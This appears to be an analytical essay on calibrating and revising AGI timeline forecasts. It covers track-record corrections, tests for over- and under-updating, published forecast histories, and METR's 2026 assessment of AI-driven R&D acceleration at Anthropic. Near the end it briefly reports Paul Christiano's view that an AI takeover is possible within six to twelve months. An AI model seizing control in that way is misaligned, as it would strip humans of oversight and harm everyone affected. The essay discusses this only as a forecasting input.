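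Vague predictions are harder to grade. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts its author made that January. The time-horizon forecast looked too conservative by early March. The author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the summer the author decided that this prediction had failed, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous.

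### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can now get a good second opinion from an AI on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the difference between several systems and superforecasters was no longer statistically significant. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines the answers of several models. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has had to extrapolate how they would do today. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

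In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, says such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that professional forecasters were still ahead and that the best bots were close to the site's combined forecast in accuracy. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes some of the stronger claims about AI forecasting.

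AI forecasters seem to make the same mistakes as people when predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Asking an AI forecaster to assume that AGI is coming soon doesn't help much. Researchers at the institute said it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow from that assumption.

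An AI system's forecast of when AGI will arrive also adds little to a forecast that already rests on public evidence. These systems draw on the same reports as everyone else, and many of them are built on the same few models. They are more useful for finding past cases, checking arithmetic and answering narrower questions, such as whether growth in computing power will slow by 2028.

### Turning a record into a weight

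Suppose that a panel's median for AGI is 24 years from now, and that the milestones it forecast in the past arrived on average in half the expected time. Taken at face value, this record says to halve the 24 years to 12. But the record is short, and some of the apparent bias will be luck. The forecaster can apply only part of the correction, using the same kind of formula as for the weight of a report:

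share of the correction to apply = t²/(t² + d²/n)

Here t is how large a bias the forecaster would have thought plausible before seeing the record, d is the spread of the panel's individual errors around its average error, and n is the number of independent questions, all on the logarithmic scale. Let t be 0.5, which means that about two panels in three would be biased by less than a factor of 1.65, and let d be 0.8. The panel's 24 years then becomes:

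| Independent questions in the record | Share of the correction applied | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 years |
| 1 | 28% | 19.8 years |
| 1.6 | 38% | 18.4 years |
| 5 | 66% | 15.2 years |
| 10 | 80% | 13.8 years |

If the panel has ten scored questions about AI and its errors on them have a correlation of 0.6, the ten questions provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, so the corrected median is 18.4 years. The row for a single question applies for anyone who thinks the whole period since 2022 was one surprise.

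The forecaster then has to decide how wrong the corrected figure could still be. The panel's usual error contributes a variance of 0.8², or 0.64, and the remaining doubt about its bias adds 0.15. AGI is also very unlike a benchmark score, and no record can show how much extra error this causes. Allowing a spread of 0.9 for it adds 0.81. The total is 1.60, an error spread of 1.27, and for a forecaster whose own spread is 0.9 the panel's weight is

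0.81/(0.81 + 1.60) = 0.34

A forecaster with a median of 12 years therefore moves to about 14. Using the panel's uncorrected 24 years, with its usual error of 0.8, would have moved them to nearly 18. Widening the error accounts for more of this difference than the correction does, and the amount of widening is based on a guess. If the panel's errors overlap with the forecaster's own, the panel would get less weight.

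Forecasts by leaders of AI companies need the opposite correction, toward later dates. Todd suggests that what they expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to AGI, a chief executive's forecast of three years would mean three to nine, though there is even less reason to trust the ratio over a period that long.

Forecasters can also use track records to decide how much weight to give each group. In the tournament's table, the experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the experts, so someone who initially trusted both groups equally would now give the experts 98% of the weight. If all four outcomes reflect the same surprise, the factor is closer to the ratio for a typical question, about 2.8, and the experts get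 74%. The choice between these weights affects the forecast less than the gap between them suggests. For example, the experts gave a 9% probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The weighted average is 5% with equal weights, 7% with 74% on the experts and 9% with 98%. Correcting for the error that both groups shared could easily change the forecast more than the choice of weights does.

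Corrections for forecasters' past errors go out of date when the forecasters learn from those errors. In 2022 superforecasters were more cautious than experts. By spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found them slightly bolder, both on AGI and on eight-hour software tasks, where their median was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Moving superforecasters' dates earlier because of their 2022 record might correct an error they had already fixed. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had fixed two errors of his own. He had assumed that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he had treated a benchmark rise from 2% to 4% as small, though on a log scale it is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%.

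### Whether a benchmark record says anything about AGI

Sceptics can object that all these scores are irrelevant because predicting an exam result and predicting AGI are different skills. The tournament gives this objection some support, since participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views about the risks facing humanity by 2100. Superforecasters also earned their reputation over short periods. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, which is impressive but far short of 24 years. Forecasters who were badly wrong about benchmarks were also right that the economy would hardly change, and the economy arguably has more to do with AGI than a mathematics test does.

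The tournament result is weaker than it looks, though, because it compares opinions about catastrophe with accuracy on a mixture of topics, including hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Nobody can show that accuracy on AI questions is unrelated to accuracy about AGI dates until more of those dates have passed. Some of the failed forecasts were also about the causes of progress rather than test scores. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters were wrong about the growth of training compute, an input to most AGI models.

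How much a panel's error about software changes its AGI date depends on how the panel arrived at that date. Suppose its 24 years consist of 6 years until AI can do most software work and 18 for everything else, such as learning on the job and gaining people's trust. If the panel assumed that software progress doubles every seven months but it is doubling every four, the 6 years shrink to about 3.4. The total becomes about 21.4 years, because the error gives no reason to change the other 18.

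A forecaster who can't tell how the panel reasoned could defend any figure from 18.4 years (with the statistical correction) to 24 years (without it). At a weight of 0.34, those two figures move the forecaster's own median from 12 years to 13.8 or 15.1, so the objection changes the result by little more than a year in this example.

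## How large a revision should be

After choosing a weight and calculating a new forecast, a forecaster can also check the revision against their past ones. If they make small revisions in the same direction every few months, they may be reacting too slowly to news, and if their forecast swings back and forth, they may be reacting too much. But someone who updates perfectly will sometimes produce either pattern, so it helps to know how often that happens.

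### Revisions you can see coming

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Next year's test results have a 30% chance of being impressive, which would take the forecaster to 40%. Dull results would take them to 18%. These numbers don't fit together, because

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.246

The forecaster expects to be at nearly 25% on average after the results, so they should either say 25% now or plan to react differently. To justify staying at 20%, they would have to drop to about 11% after dull results. In general, a forecaster's present probability for a fixed event must equal the average of their possible future probabilities, because any difference between the two is already a reason to revise.

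The rule concerns the average, so the direction of the next revision can still be predictable. Suppose AGI has a 2.45% chance of arriving in any given year, which adds up to 20% over the nine years to the end of 2035. If 2027 passes without AGI or any other news, only eight years are left and the forecaster should say 18%. They can be almost certain that this will happen, but they shouldn't go down to 18% today, because in the rare case where AGI arrives in 2027 they will go up to 100%:

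0.9755 × 0.18 + 0.0245 × 1 = 0.20

Forecasts above 50% tend to rise more often than they fall. Someone who gives AGI by 2060 an 80% chance might read a study that had a 60% chance of being bullish if AGI will arrive by then and a 40% chance if it won't. Overall, they should expect a 56% chance of a bullish result, which would raise their forecast to 86%, and a 44% chance of a result that would lower it to 73%. The rise is more likely but smaller, so the expected change is zero.

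### Why a median date can keep slipping

The rule doesn't apply to median dates. With a constant 2.45% chance each year, the median is always 28 years away. At the end of 2026, the median date is the end of 2054, and if a year passes without AGI, it becomes the end of 2055. The forecaster can predict this one-year delay with 97.5% confidence. Even allowing for the small chance that AGI arrives during the year, they should expect their median date to move about 0.3 years later on average. People joke that AGI has been a few decades away for a long time, and someone who believed in a constant yearly chance would have said so every year without making a mistake.

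How far the date should slip depends on the shape of the distribution. The forecaster with a median of 12 years and a spread of 0.9 thinks AGI is very unlikely in the first year, so a year without AGI moves their date by only about two weeks, while five such years would move it by about two and a half years. Forecasters who want to know whether they are updating too slowly should therefore record their probabilities for fixed dates, such as 2030, 2035 and 2050, as well as their median.

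### A test for too much movement

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the rule about averages into a test that works without knowing what news the forecaster saw. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is zero when the forecaster is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. They measure movement by squaring every change in the probability and adding up the squares. If a forecaster goes from p to q, then

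(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side is zero on average because q must equal p on average, so the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Once 2035 is over, the forecaster will know whether AGI arrived, and their uncertainty will be zero. If they start at 20%, they should expect a total movement of 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16, by then. A single jump from 20% to 50% contributes 0.30², or 0.09, which is more than half of that. At 50% their uncertainty has risen to 0.25, so they should expect another 0.25 of movement, for a total of 0.34. The average over all forecasts that start at 20% is still 0.16, because those that don't jump mostly sink towards zero and move much less.

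If a forecaster goes from 20% to 50% and back, the squared changes add up to 0.18, and they are as uncertain as when they started. This can happen to anyone once or twice. If a forecaster moves ten points up or down every month, the squared changes add up to 0.12 a year. If they are still near 20% after several years, they have probably been mistaking noise for evidence.

One can prove very little from a single forecaster's record, though. Under a bound derived by Augenblick and Rabin, a forecaster who starts at 20% would need total movement (the sum of squared changes) of about 2.2, or 25 jumps of 30 percentage points, before anyone could rule out good updating with 95% confidence. The true limit is probably lower because the bound is cautious, but few AGI forecasters come near the bound.

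Nobody can show from a single forecaster's record that they have moved too little. The forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI has an 80% chance of reaching 2036 without it. In that case, their record will show nine small decreases in a row and a total movement of less than 0.005, although the expected total was 0.16. They would look stubborn even though every revision was correct.

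The test becomes useful with many questions, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 19 settled questions if the forecasts start at 20%. A forecaster could collect that many on benchmark scores and company revenue, but not on AGI. They should also avoid testing revisions that start at exactly 50%, because (2p − 1) is then zero whatever the forecaster does.

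Sequences of dates are harder still to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of means could come from a rational person, since big swings are normal for someone with a wide enough distribution. Testing a sequence requires knowing the variance at each step, because the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in variance. Most people who publish AGI timelines have given only a median for most of their revisions.

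### How people react to evidence

In experiments on advice, people usually move less than they should towards someone else's estimate. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger on this bias, and work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues on people's reluctance to trust algorithms. One likely cause of the bias is that people remember their own reasons but see only the adviser's conclusion. A long AGI report reduces this imbalance by including its reasons.

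Revising too little does less harm than revising too much by the same factor. For the 12-year forecaster and the 4-year report, the weight formula gave 0.36. On the logarithmic scale, the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.81 if they ignore the report and 0.52 if they use the right weight. At half the right weight it is 0.59, so they still get three quarters of the benefit. At twice the right weight it is 0.81, the same as ignoring the report. These proportions hold for any report, so someone who can't decide between two weights can expect a smaller error if they choose one near the lower end.

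How people react also depends on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a choice between two equally likely possibilities, then showed them signals with 16 known levels of reliability. People treated the very weakest signals as twice as strong as they were, reacted about correctly to signals that were right 64% of the time (a Bayes factor of about 1.8), and underreacted to strong ones.

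The participants' average behaviour fits a simple formula. If the true strength of a signal is S, measured as the logarithm of its Bayes factor, people reacted as though it were 0.88 × S^0.76. The experiment started everyone at 50%, but if the same formula applies to a forecaster at 15%, it gives:

| True Bayes factor | Factor people act on | Correct new forecast | Typical new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
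| 1.1 | 1.16 | 16% | 17% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 41% | 35% |
| 9 | 5.0 | 61% | 47% |

An error of one point in the first row matters because most AI news is about as weak as the evidence in that row, so small errors add up. Ten independent signals, each with a factor of 1.1, should take a forecaster from 15% to 31%. Someone who overreacts to each one as it arrives ends up at 44%. People who see several signals at once underreact instead, because they pay too little attention to how many there are. A forecaster who revises after every model release should therefore watch for overreaction, and one who reviews a quarter's news at once should watch for underreaction.

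Augenblick and colleagues found similar behaviour where people had money at stake. They examined more than five million bets on sports events and four million daily prices of options on the American stock market. With months to go, prices moved a lot even though the news contained little information about the final outcome. In the last two weeks before an option expired, when news was more informative, prices moved by the right amount or too little. AGI forecasts resemble the early period, since most of the evidence is about an event years away. However, the participants did better with practice, and someone who has followed AI for years may be less prone to overreact or underreact.

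### Small steps in forecasting tournaments

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 forecasters in a geopolitical tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm ran between 2011 and 2015. Questions typically stayed open for about three months, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. On average, they made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 percentage points when they revised it. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed theirs by 11 points.

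The researchers divided forecasters by how often and how far they moved. On an accuracy score where zero is perfect and higher is worse, people who made frequent, small revisions averaged 0.29, and those who made rare, large ones averaged 0.43. To avoid crediting people for luck, the researchers measured revisions on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half.

In a study by Atanasov and colleagues, forecasters who revised in small steps did better mainly because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. The study therefore doesn't support making smaller revisions. People who revised often started no better than anyone else and improved over time. When the researchers recalculated everyone's last forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller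 ones, though the average gain from larger revisions was only 0.3%. So a forecaster who made up an AGI date in five minutes should expect to revise it heavily when they first read a careful report.

Augenblick and Rabin tested data from the same tournament, covering nearly 300 questions and more than 3,000 forecasters, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The two results are compatible despite seeming to conflict, because the simulation scored only each person's last forecast, while the movement test counts every change. A forecaster can change a forecast too much from week to week and still finish too far from the right answer. Atanasov and colleagues applied the same test and also found too much movement on average. Only the forecasters who took small steps moved by about the right amount.

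Small revisions seem to do harm in one situation, when experts use them to adjust the output of a statistical model. Atanasov and colleagues mention a study by Robert Fildes and colleagues in which large adjustments improved the forecasts and small ones made them worse, perhaps because the experts made small changes to show that they were paying attention. If someone reruns an AGI model and then wants to move the result by a few months, it is probably better to leave the result as it is.

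### How much long debates change minds

The experiments above used brief signals, but people can spend months arguing about AI. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for writing rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, yet experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end. The institute then tried a more intensive debate, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. That debate was about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe before 2100, so its results may not carry over to AGI dates.

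In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in probability but only 8% in log-odds. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments in the project.

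The two groups had reason to move little, because most of the arguments had been public for years and people shouldn't revise much when they hear a familiar argument again. They also disagreed about things that evidence from the next few years could hardly settle. They searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Both groups also said that whether their own peers changed their minds would be highly informative. If everyone waits for their peers, the group may move more slowly than its evidence justifies.

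The two groups had oddly similar timelines. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But their median estimates of when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future were 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried participants. Someone who heard only that the groups disagreed about AI might have assumed they disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and so revised the wrong forecast.

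Researchers in other fields have also found that debate tends to shift views only partly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked on joint studies with people they disagreed with. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Published forecasts that slid in one direction

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full history of its two best-known authors' medians for AGI:

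| When | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

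Of the histories here, Lifland's looks the most like a case of updating too slowly. He moved his forecast earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been 1 in 16. His own explanations also suggest that he was too slow at first. In 2021 he was discounting the views of people who worked on AI because he thought the field attracts people who expect AGI soon. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, but he moved his median only from 2060 to 2050. According to the AI Futures Project, he has since forgotten exactly why he made the next two moves, which together took 15 years off his forecast.

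Kokotajlo made nearly all of his revision at once. His median went from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November, although the November date was for a point of no return, not for AGI. It then stayed between 2027 and 2030 for five years while other forecasters moved towards him. Their movement doesn't show that his revision was the right size, because forecasters can also move towards someone who is overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and one person gives each a 99% chance. If nine of the events happen, the crowd moves towards that person nine times out of ten, but the person still scores worse than the crowd because of the tenth. Kokotajlo's early revision will be easier to judge once more of the forecast dates have passed.

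A very uncertain forecaster should expect large revisions. Metaculus's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 by February 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that good forecasters spend their lives watching others update slowly in predictable directions, and wondered whether Metaculus would do better by forecasting its own forecast three years ahead. The site's 25th percentile in February 2026 was 2029, which implies a spread of about 1.15 on the logarithmic scale. If its distribution was equally wide in 2020, though, even a perfect forecaster would have seen the median move earlier by at least this much about one time in 11.

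The slide in Metaculus's forecast makes it more likely, but not certain, that its members update too slowly. Another reason to suspect this is that they lose little by leaving old forecasts in place. If such a slide is twice as common among slow updaters as among good forecasters, someone who began with even odds should end up two-thirds sure that Metaculus was slow to update. They shouldn't count Lifland's slide as independent evidence, because the same AI results surprised both him and the Metaculus members.

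Samotsvety, the forecasting team with a strong record, changed its mind much faster. In late 2022 its members gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Samotsvety, 2023) reports new forecasts from eight of them in January 2023, which averaged 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Interpolating gives about 50% by 2042. Going from 32% to 50% is 0.032 of movement, measured as the square of the change. They should have expected 0.218 in total by the end of 2042, so they made about 15% of that movement within a few months.

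This revision could be an overreaction to an exciting winter for AI. The members say they had been using the latest systems, that other people were building new applications on them, and that Microsoft was in talks to invest more in OpenAI. But they also say they had spent more time thinking about the question and now relied less on general rules about how long unprecedented things take. If their first forecast was hasty, a large correction was appropriate, and the geopolitical tournament suggests that this is common. Their numbers alone don't show which explanation is right.

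### Published forecasts that changed direction

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, in four steps that began in February 2025. He attributed the first step mainly to Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and the August step followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In July 2025, Lifland also began to move his date later. His reasons that year included corrections to the *AI 2027* model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In April 2026, both forecasters moved their medians for AGI earlier by about a year and a half.

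A calculation like Augenblick and Rabin's can estimate how much more certain Kokotajlo should have become. On a logarithmic scale of years from the start of 2025, the squares of his five moves add up to 0.34. If his spread started at 0.9, it should have fallen to about 0.69 by April 2026 to balance that movement. If it hardly fell, he probably moved too much. This is uncertain because he often gave only a year, so a change from 2027 to 2028 counts as a full year here but could have been a few weeks.

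In the AI Futures Project's April revision, Kokotajlo cut the task length needed for an automated coder from three years to one, based on his impression of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. This looks most like an overreaction, because the other reasons for the revision had more data behind them. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. That is roughly a third of the total change in his median for an automated coder, which moved by about a year and a half.

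If the April revision had been mostly noise, the group would probably have reversed some of it later. Instead, by August 2026 the group had added its methods based on revenue and coding uplift, and its dates had become slightly earlier still. This is mild evidence for the April revision, though it would be stronger if different people had chosen the new inputs.

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives his reasons. He had thought that AI might make a sudden leap in 2025, perhaps to software tasks that take people eight hours, as companies did much more training by trial and error. Instead, progress had been only somewhat faster than usual.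 The length of task that AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024, and he expected it to double about every 170 days from then on.

He also thought that for full automation by 2029, AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by about the start of 2028, which required the length of tasks it could complete to double every 96 days. He gave that a 25% chance, and even then he expected it to take more than another year for AI to replace research engineers.

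The two revisions are consistent. Before GPT-5, his numbers implied that if full automation hadn't happened by 2029, there was a 33% chance it would happen by 2033. Afterwards they implied 35%. He had become more doubtful about the next few years but had hardly changed his mind about the period after that, which makes sense if he had learned that a sudden leap hadn't happened. He even thought steady growth was a reason to trust the longer trend a little more.

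Someone commenting on the post asked whether he was reacting too much to one release, since OpenAI might have been trying to build a cheap model and not its most impressive one. The size of his revision can be checked against the rule about averages. Suppose he had given a leap in 2025 a 30% chance. If its absence took him from 25% to 15%, its arrival should have taken him to 48%, because

0.30 × 0.48 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.25

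If a leap would really have raised his forecast to 48%, the drop to 15% was the right size. If a leap would have raised it only to 35%, he should have dropped to about 21%. By April 2026, AI Futures thought task lengths were doubling every four to four and a half months, faster than the 170 days he had expected. In hindsight, he lowered his forecast too far, but the data he had in August 2025 may still have justified the drop.

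## A worked case: the estimates of November 2026

Greenblatt used public results when he revised his dates after GPT-5, but in November 2026 forecasters had to react to a measurement they mostly couldn't check. METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI, but Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its date for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, largely because of METR's report. Anyone who read both that week could easily have counted METR's finding twice.

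### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5, after eleven weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

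*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's summary of what its staff could see. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

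METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Overall, METR judged that models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

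The 1.9 depends a good deal on how one analyzes the data. Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

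Unreleased models also affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

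METR had less evidence about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current speedup, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

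METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Readers can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

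### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project had last updated its forecasts in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the 80% is a share of a doubling on a log scale, the calculation is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Daniel Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's models, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. The group estimated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

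Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. All the authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They reached that date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
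| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much AI speeds up software research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

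In the last method, the group ran their existing model many times, discarded the runs that didn't match METR's speedup estimate of 1.7, and looked at the dates in the rest. This treats the 1.7 as correct. It also relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model, which is where a model is least trustworthy. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 in May, the dates became later. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

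The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also gave three days of talks and a long interview that month. thezvi reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This is hard to use in a timeline forecast because a takeover is a different milestone from AGI, and "potential" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance. A forecaster shouldn't pool this estimate with others as if it were a median of nine months.

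thezvi thought the moves towards earlier dates were in the right direction but that some people were going too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The argument about research compute

Some of the sceptical replies accept that Anthropic has sped up but doubt that AI caused most of the speedup. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute for experiments matters too. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after allowing for this extra compute.

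He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In a simplified version of the argument, progress doubles when labour, including AI's contribution, and compute both double. The extra labour contributes a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute contributes 2^0.45, or 1.37, so labour accounts for 55% of the doubling on a log scale. If labour and compute together account for only 80% of the doubling, as METR estimates, and other causes account for the rest, labour's share is 55% of 80%, or 44%. The speedup from AI labour is then 2^0.44, or about 1.36, compared with the AI Futures Project's 1.7.

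According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. 1.36 is only a little above that range, which would make the news a lot less surprising.

A forecaster should be more careful about extending the past year's acceleration into 2027 if much of it came from growth in research compute. AI labour can keep growing as models improve, but a company that moves compute into research will eventually run out of compute to move. This limit applies even if AI caused the acceleration indirectly, by making compute more useful and so leading Anthropic to buy or reassign it.

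The same formula gives a rough check on the employees' answers. If research labour became 12 times as productive and compute stayed the same, software progress would be 3.9 times as fast, well above what METR measured. A 1.7-fold speedup is also more impressive than it sounds, because AI would have to make labour about 2.6 times as productive to achieve it through labour alone.

### Putting the reports in the forecaster's terms

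The forecaster from the earlier example gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. METR's report describes how fast one company's models are improving on tasks with clear answers, but it gives no date for AGI or any other milestone. To use the report as evidence about AGI, the forecaster needs some view of what a faster pace will lead to.

The AI Futures update does contain dates. The milestone closest to AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the authors give a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, assuming development at full speed. To convert that into an answer to the forecaster's question, suppose (all three of these numbers are invented) that the authors would say 80% by the end of 2030, that a serious slowdown has a 35% chance, and that AGI would still arrive by then 20% of the time if there is one:

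0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.59

The allowance for a slowdown is bigger than it would have been a year earlier because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down.

### What readers already knew

A forecaster who had followed the subject would have seen much of this coming:

- In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, mainly because of reasoning models.
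- In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).
- In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* adds that AI either led or collaborated on more than 90% of it.
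- About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's document for its Opus 5.5 model put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document was also public before METR published.

A reader in late September could have known that Anthropic claimed a speedup of at least 1.5 times and had denied a doubling in August. METR's 1.9 isn't far above 1.7, so the number itself should have only mildly surprised a careful reader. METR added an outside judgement that the measurement was roughly right, a guess at AI's share, and the opinion that no obvious bottleneck was near.

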